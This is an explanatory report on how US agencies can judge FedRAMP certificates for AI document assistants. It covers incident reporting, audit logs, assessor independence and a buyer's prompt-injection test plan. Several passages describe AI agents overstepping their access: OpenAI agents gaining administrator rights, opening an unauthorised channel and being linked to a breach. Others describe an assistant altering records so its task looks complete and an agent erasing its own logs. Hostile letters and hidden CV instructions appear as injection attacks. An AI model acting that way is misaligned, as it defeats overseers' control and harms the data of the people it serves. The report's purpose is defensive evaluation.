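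The false report, like a jailbreak that breaks an agency's rules, could be an incident without being reportable. FedRAMP's definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker, but *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (FedRAMP, 2026) requires reporting only for incidents that harm or threaten the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data.

| What the assistant does on its own | Must the provider report it under this rule? |
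|---|---|
| Emails an internal file to the wrong outside address | Yes, because the file is no longer confidential |
| Alters complaint records so that its task appears complete | Yes, because the records are no longer accurate |
| Sends so many requests that the service stops for a day | No, if only availability suffers |
| Submits a false report on another agency's website | Probably not, unless the form exposes the first agency's data |

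A Class C provider must send its first report of a reportable incident within one hour if the impact is N3 or higher, and within 24 hours if it is N2. For the more serious incidents, a Class B provider has six hours and a Class D provider has 15 minutes. A provider that doesn't promptly estimate the impact must assume N5.

By this measure, OpenAI wouldn't have had to report the Hugging Face breach if, as the company found, no customer data was affected. An agency using GPT-5.6 would still have had good reason to want to know about it. FedRAMP's *Incident Communications Procedures* (2025) was broader and required providers to report incidents to FedRAMP and all their agency customers within an hour. The narrower rule spares agencies many minor reports, but an agency that wants to hear when a provider's model attacks or misleads an outside organisation should require such reports in its contract.

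FedRAMP's vulnerability deadlines also depend on whether a vulnerability is likely exploitable, which requires that a "likely threat actor" be able to reach it. A provider could argue that no such actor is involved when an assistant oversteps on its own. If that argument succeeded, the deadline at N4 would be 64 days instead of four. The assessor could answer that FedRAMP's definition of a vulnerability includes unintentional weaknesses, and that an attacker who learned of the assistant's behavior could exploit it.

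### What an investigator needs from the logs

Suppose an assistant emails an internal report to an outside address, and the email log shows only that the assistant sent it from an employee's account. The cause could be a hostile letter, the employee, a recent change of model or the assistant's own mistake. NIST's control on the content of audit records, AU-3, calls for the type, time, place, source and outcome of an event and the identities involved, but an investigator would need more than that to tell these causes apart.

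| Record | What it helps the investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with its settings and system instructions | Whether the behaviour began after an update |
| The employee's full prompt and the earlier conversation | Whether the employee asked for the report to go out |
| Retrieved content, including the source of each passage | Whether a letter contained hostile instructions |
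| Tool calls, with every address, attachment and result, including blocked attempts | What the assistant tried to do and what actually happened |
| Identity of the employee, the assistant and anyone who approved the action | Whose permissions the assistant used and who agreed to the email |

All five records should carry the same request number. Otherwise, the investigator may have the letter and the email but no proof that the model read the letter before sending the email.

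The investigator can then put the same material into a test copy of the assistant and remove one element at a time. If the assistant sends the report in 20 of 100 runs when the letter is in the context, and in no runs when it is removed, the letter is the likely cause. The investigator needs the model version that was in use during the incident, which the model company may already have retired.

The assistant must not be able to change or delete its own logs. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's research systems, and an agent with such access might be able to erase the evidence of what it did. The provider should immediately send each record to a separate system that the assistant's account can't alter. An assessor can check this by using that account to try to delete an entry.

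Providers also have to keep logs long enough to trace an incident back to its start. OpenAI traced the first message in the agents' unauthorised channel to 12 May and connected their activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, 69 days later. If logs had been kept for only 30 days, investigators would have lost the earliest records. Keeping every prompt for months creates a privacy risk, so the provider could delete the text of ordinary conversations sooner and keep the model versions, tool calls and identities for longer. An alert should immediately suspend deletion for the conversations involved.

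## How far a buyer can rely on a certificate

An agency needs to judge the quality of an assessment before it buys the document assistant, rather than waiting for an incident to reveal it. That means knowing who did the assessment, whether they were able to test a model, how much they examined and when they did it.

### Who pays the assessor

The provider hires and pays the assessor, so a firm that reports too many problems may lose the client to a competitor. FedRAMP (2026) tries to limit this pressure by barring firms from assessing a service within two years of advising on it. Its performance standards also require assessments to be "not influenced by provider demands", and a firm that loses its recognition twice can't regain it.

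Such rules work better against conflicts of interest than against lack of effort. Two competent firms that check whether a disk is encrypted should get the same answer, so a careless firm risks being caught. But if a firm reports that no prompt injection succeeded, the customer can't tell from the result whether the assistant is resistant or the attacks were weak. A provider that wants a clean report therefore has a reason to hire the weaker tester, even if both are honest.

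### The GCC High investigation

In March 2026 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica described how FedRAMP came to approve Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. Its reporters used internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. The dispute over the approval was about ordinary cloud security, mainly encryption, not language models.

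The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside firm had assessed it, and FedRAMP began its review that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data travels between servers and where Microsoft encrypts and decrypts it, and offered to start with email alone. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out those details. By October 2023, FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions without getting what it had asked for, and it ended the review.

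Microsoft and the Justice Department objected, and FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. That team reviewed only two of the product's many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because several agencies were already using it, but it attached conditions and warned of unknown risks in a cover report.

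Microsoft had hired two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, as assessors. According to a former reviewer, both privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they couldn't get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged firms to pass on criticism they were unwilling to put in an official report. Kratos still recommended Microsoft's product. It stands by that recommendation and denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully examine. Coalfire declined to answer questions. ProPublica had reported earlier that Microsoft hired Kratos for both its initial authorizations and the annual assessments that followed, so a single client could bring an assessor years of work.

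Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, argued that FedRAMP should have accepted the work of assessors it had approved, or raised its doubts with them. *Built on Trust* (Lorimer, 2026), Microsoft's public reply, called the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". Lorimer is right that FedRAMP often attaches conditions to an authorization, but doesn't address the finding that the last team examined only two services.

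GSA, which runs FedRAMP, didn't answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. It also denied that payment creates an inherent conflict of interest for assessors who meet professional standards, and said that assessors who run into problems should record them as a formal finding. By this account, the warnings in the cover report gave agencies enough information, and each agency had to act on them. But agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, and by March FedRAMP had only about two dozen employees.

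Encryption is relatively easy to check, because data at any point on its route is either encrypted or not. If FedRAMP's reviewers couldn't establish this in more than four years, buyers should be even more careful with claims about how a model treats hostile text. Even a fully cooperative provider can't show that behavior in a diagram. But buyers can test a model from outside much more easily than they can inspect encryption between a provider's servers. Any customer with an account and permission can give the document assistant a letter containing hostile text and see how it responds.

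GCC High was also hard to refuse because agencies already depended on it. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares the government's enthusiasm for AI with its earlier rush to the cloud, and describes agreements that let agencies buy AI tools at favourable prices. A cheap assistant could spread through several agencies before anyone had tested it properly, and withdrawing it would then disrupt their work.

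### What assessors must know and check

FedRAMP's rules for recognising assessors don't mention AI. They leave the qualifications of individual staff to requirements kept by A2LA, the body that accredits the firms. In a proposed revision of those requirements, FedRAMP would have penetration testers show two years' experience, hold at least one security certification from a set list and pass an exam that includes attacking a network of Windows and Linux machines. Testers would also train on the six attack vectors from FedRAMP's older guidance. None of the training topics concerns language models, so a tester could meet all of these requirements without ever having attacked one.

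FedRAMP proposed the changes partly because assessors persistently fell short in documentation and in the accuracy and completeness of their testing. Assessment teams are also small. In 2023 A2LA required three people for most FedRAMP assessments and two for some lighter ones. A buyer should ask whether anyone on the team had tested a language model before, and how that person adapted the attacks when the first ones failed.

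The current rules do give a capable assessor grounds to test a provider's safeguards. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to check that each measure the provider has documented achieves its intended outcome, and they can't rely only on documents or screenshots. If the provider lists a prompt filter among its measures, the assessor must therefore find out whether it works. A provider that lists no such filter avoids this test, much like Company C in the SOC 2 example.

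An assessor who raises the question anyway may meet resistance. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", meaning requirements that they can't find in writing. This protects providers from the kind of unwritten standard Microsoft complained about, but it also helps a provider that doesn't want its model attacked. Assessors must also check every applicable FedRAMP rule, which adds hundreds of items. FedRAMP expects most of these checks to be "quick and simple", but they leave less time for attacking the model, which is slower and more complicated.

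When FedRAMP certifies a service without a sponsoring agency, the assessor no longer writes a separate report or recommends for or against certification. Instead, the provider puts the assessor's summaries in the certification package, and the assessor confirms that the provider hasn't changed their meaning. The summaries should describe what the assessor examined, what failed and what remained in dispute. If an agency finds no test of the model in the summaries, it should treat the model as untested.

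Assessors also depend on providers to show them the real service. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, whom it accuses of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors during demonstrations. The former employee has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors haven't charged Accenture. A provider could easily make a language model look safer in a demonstration by temporarily tightening its filters.

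### Samples and old evidence

FedRAMP lets providers use representative samples if they document and explain them. Sampling works well for large numbers of similar components. If an assessor checks 60 randomly chosen storage areas out of several thousand and finds all of them encrypted, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are unencrypted.

A sample of ordinary conversations says much less about prompt injection, because attacks are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains hostile text, a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including one:

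1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The sample would nearly always look clean, however badly the assistant might respond to an attack. The tester has to create the attacks.

How old the evidence can be depends on the route and class. A 20x provider in Classes B to D must have an assessor examine every indicator at least once a year. Under Rev5, some controls need assessment every year and the rest only every three years, although FedRAMP recommends assessing all of them each time. For Classes C and D, the annual list includes input validation (SI-10) and red team exercises, which could cover the model but don't have to. The Class B list includes neither of these, but it does include penetration testing.

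A provider that adopts a new model every ten weeks will change models about five times between annual assessments. At that rate, a Class B provider under Rev5 could change models 15 times before anyone reassessed its input validation. Regular reports only partly cover these changes, because FedRAMP is replacing monthly submissions with reports every three months, and a model could enter and leave service between two reports. The buyer should therefore compare the date of each test with the date the current model entered service.

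### The legal presumption of adequacy

US law discourages federal agencies from repeating FedRAMP's work. Section 3613(e) of title 44, reproduced in Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023), requires agencies to presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for their own authorization to operate. According to Inside Government Contracts' *FY2023 NDAA Makes Notable Changes to FedRAMP Program* (2023), agencies must also check whether a service already has an authorization and reuse existing assessments where practicable.

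FedRAMP is meant to avoid duplicate reviews. Before it existed, each agency vetted a service separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. If 20 agencies had each spent 480 hours reviewing Microsoft's GCC High, they would have spent 9,600 hours in total and asked Microsoft many of the same questions 20 times.

Even with this presumption, agencies remain responsible for complying with federal information security law. The head of an agency can also decide that there is a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond FedRAMP's for a particular control.

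In the preview of its rules published in May 2026, FedRAMP applied the same principle to vulnerabilities. An agency should not ask a provider for more vulnerability information than FedRAMP requires unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. An agency that does ask must notify FedRAMP.

It is less clear how the presumption applies when nobody has run the relevant test. If the package does not test how the document assistant handles hostile letters, the agency can argue that there is no assessment of that risk to presume adequate. The provider can reply that its package satisfied FedRAMP and that the agency is adding a requirement. The agency can avoid much of this argument by recording a specific need under SI-10. It could explain, for example, that the assistant reads letters from the public and can email internal files, and that the package contains no test of the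 two together. A general request for "all information about AI risks" would be much harder to justify.

Providers can save time by answering such a request once, with a test report in the package that every agency can use. If 30 agencies each sent a questionnaire that took ten hours to complete, the provider would spend 300 hours on them. The notices would also help FedRAMP, because if many agencies reported the same gap, that would be evidence that FedRAMP's rules should cover it. Private buyers don't have to follow the presumption and can ask for whatever the provider is willing to supply.

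### Machine-readable evidence and automated grading

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) says that 20x will make evidence "clearer, more measurable, and more reusable". Providers supply much of this evidence in machine-readable form, so an agency could check a hundred packages for missing entries or old dates in minutes. Software can also detect that a setting has changed since the previous day, which an annual assessment might miss.

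A correctly formatted package can still be wrong. FedRAMP holds the provider responsible for the package's accuracy and completeness, even when an assessor or an outside tool supplies the information. The table shows how much automated checks could verify for the document assistant.

| Entry in the package | What software can check | What a person still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt filter is on | The current setting | Whether reworded attacks get past it |
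| Model name and version | Whether the version has changed since the last test | Whether the new version behaves differently |
| No successes in 300 injection attempts | The date and the arithmetic | Whether the attacks were any good |
| List of third-party resources | Whether each one has a certificate | Whether the provider left any out |

The Cloud Security Alliance's tool Valid-AI-ted uses language models to grade providers' written answers. According to Campus Technology's *New Cloud Security Auditing Tool Utilizes AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments*, the Alliance introduced it for STAR Level 1 self-assessments, which had varied in quality and often left customers to interpret them. The tool compares a provider's answers with the Cloud Controls Matrix, scores each subject area and points out gaps. Providers that score well enough receive a badge. Alliance members can submit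 as often as they like for free, while others pay $595 and can resubmit up to ten times.

A tool that grades providers' questionnaire answers is useful to a buyer with dozens of questionnaires to compare, because it applies the same criteria to all of them and can pick out vague or incomplete answers. But it grades only the written answers and doesn't test the service by attacking it. A provider that claims to filter hostile text might get a low score for a vague answer, add a paragraph about its procedures and pass the next time without changing the filter. Repeated feedback can improve security if the provider fixes the gaps rather than just rewriting its answers.

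A dishonest provider might use prompt injection against the grader by hiding instructions in an answer, as the job candidate did in the CV. The Alliance could reduce this risk by having people check a sample of high scores against the original answers.

### Whether certification predicts security

Certificates would be more valuable if certified services suffered fewer breaches than similar uncertified ones. In 2023 Chinese hackers stole emails from senior US officials through GCC, a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud that FedRAMP had authorized. The breach shows that authorization doesn't guarantee security, but individual cases can't establish whether certified services are breached less often.

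Counting reported breaches could give the wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 certified services have 50 breaches and 1,000 uncertified services have 100. If the certified providers detect and report 80% of their breaches and the others report 30%, the public will hear of 40 breaches at certified services and only 30 at uncertified ones, so the safer group will look worse. The comparison is also biased in the other direction if companies with good security are more likely to seek certification.

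Researchers would also need to know how many people use each service and what they use it for. According to Will, FedRAMP lacks the data to show how widely agencies use products certified under the 20x pilot.

The attack tests on language models by Gray Swan, FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute compare models or their safeguards, not certified services with uncertified ones, so they can't show whether certification makes an assistant harder to attack. A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by giving the same hostile documents to the government and commercial versions of one product. Both versions would need the same files and tools, since the government version might otherwise do better only because it can do less. Without such a comparison for a product, a buyer shouldn't assume that its certificate means attacks succeed less often.

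### A buyer's review of the document assistant

Suppose an agency wants the document assistant to summarise complaints from the public and email the summaries to managers. The service has a full 20x certificate at Class C. The agency can start with the product's page on the Marketplace, where FedRAMP has listed third-party resources since 2 November 2026. The list separates certified resources from uncertified ones and describes how the service uses each, so the agency can see whether it needs to ask the model company further questions.

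The agency then reads the assessor's summaries and decides what it still needs.

| Subject | Accept from the certificate | Ask the provider for | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting and storage | Encryption, backups and physical security, unless the summaries record a dispute | Nothing more | None |
| File permissions | Access rules for the original files | How soon the search index reflects a change in permissions | Ben's attempts to find Ana's file |
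| Hostile text | Only tests that the summaries describe | Number of attempts and successes, model version and tester's experience | 30 hostile letters, ten times each |
| Outgoing data | Firewall settings | A list of every link, image and tool that can send data | An email to an unlisted address and an answer containing an outside image |
| Model company | Its infrastructure, if its certificate covers this model | Provenance record and terms on retention, human review and training | Whether the log shows the expected model version |
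| Ordinary work | Nothing | Current filter settings | The agency's 300 real tasks |

An agency that requests information beyond the FedRAMP package records its demonstrable need for it and notifies FedRAMP where the rules require it. The agency also gets written permission from the provider and the model company to run test attacks, and runs them in a trial account with invented files.

Suppose Ben never finds Ana's file, and the email tool rejects unlisted addresses. In 12 of the 300 attempts with hostile letters, the assistant tries to email an internal report to an outsider, but the tool blocks it every time. All 12 cases involve the same two letters. The model therefore follows the attacker's instructions in 4% of attempts overall, but in 60% of attempts with those two letters, so the agency shouldn't rely on the model to refuse.

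The block on outside addresses did work, and the agency can reasonably approve the assistant on condition that it stays in place. Other results would lead to different decisions:

| What the agency finds | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| Ben can read Ana's file | Refuse until the provider fixes the fault and passes the same test |
| A hostile letter gets data out of the service | Refuse, or remove either the outside letters or every route the data could take |
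| The provider has no injection results and won't allow a test | Keep outside text away from internal files and tools |
| The provider won't disclose which model answers | Allow public information only |
| The model company's staff may read prompts, and the contract can't prevent it | Keep confidential files out of the assistant |
| The assistant blocks a third of incident response tasks | Let other teams use it, but don't let analysts depend on it |

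The agency should also plan how it would stop using the assistant. It could begin with 50 employees and a 90-day authorization, and keep its old complaint process running in the meantime. If the provider removed the block on outside addresses or switched to an untested model, the agency could end the trial without much disruption. Stopping would be much harder once the whole department depended on the assistant, as agencies came to depend on GCC High.
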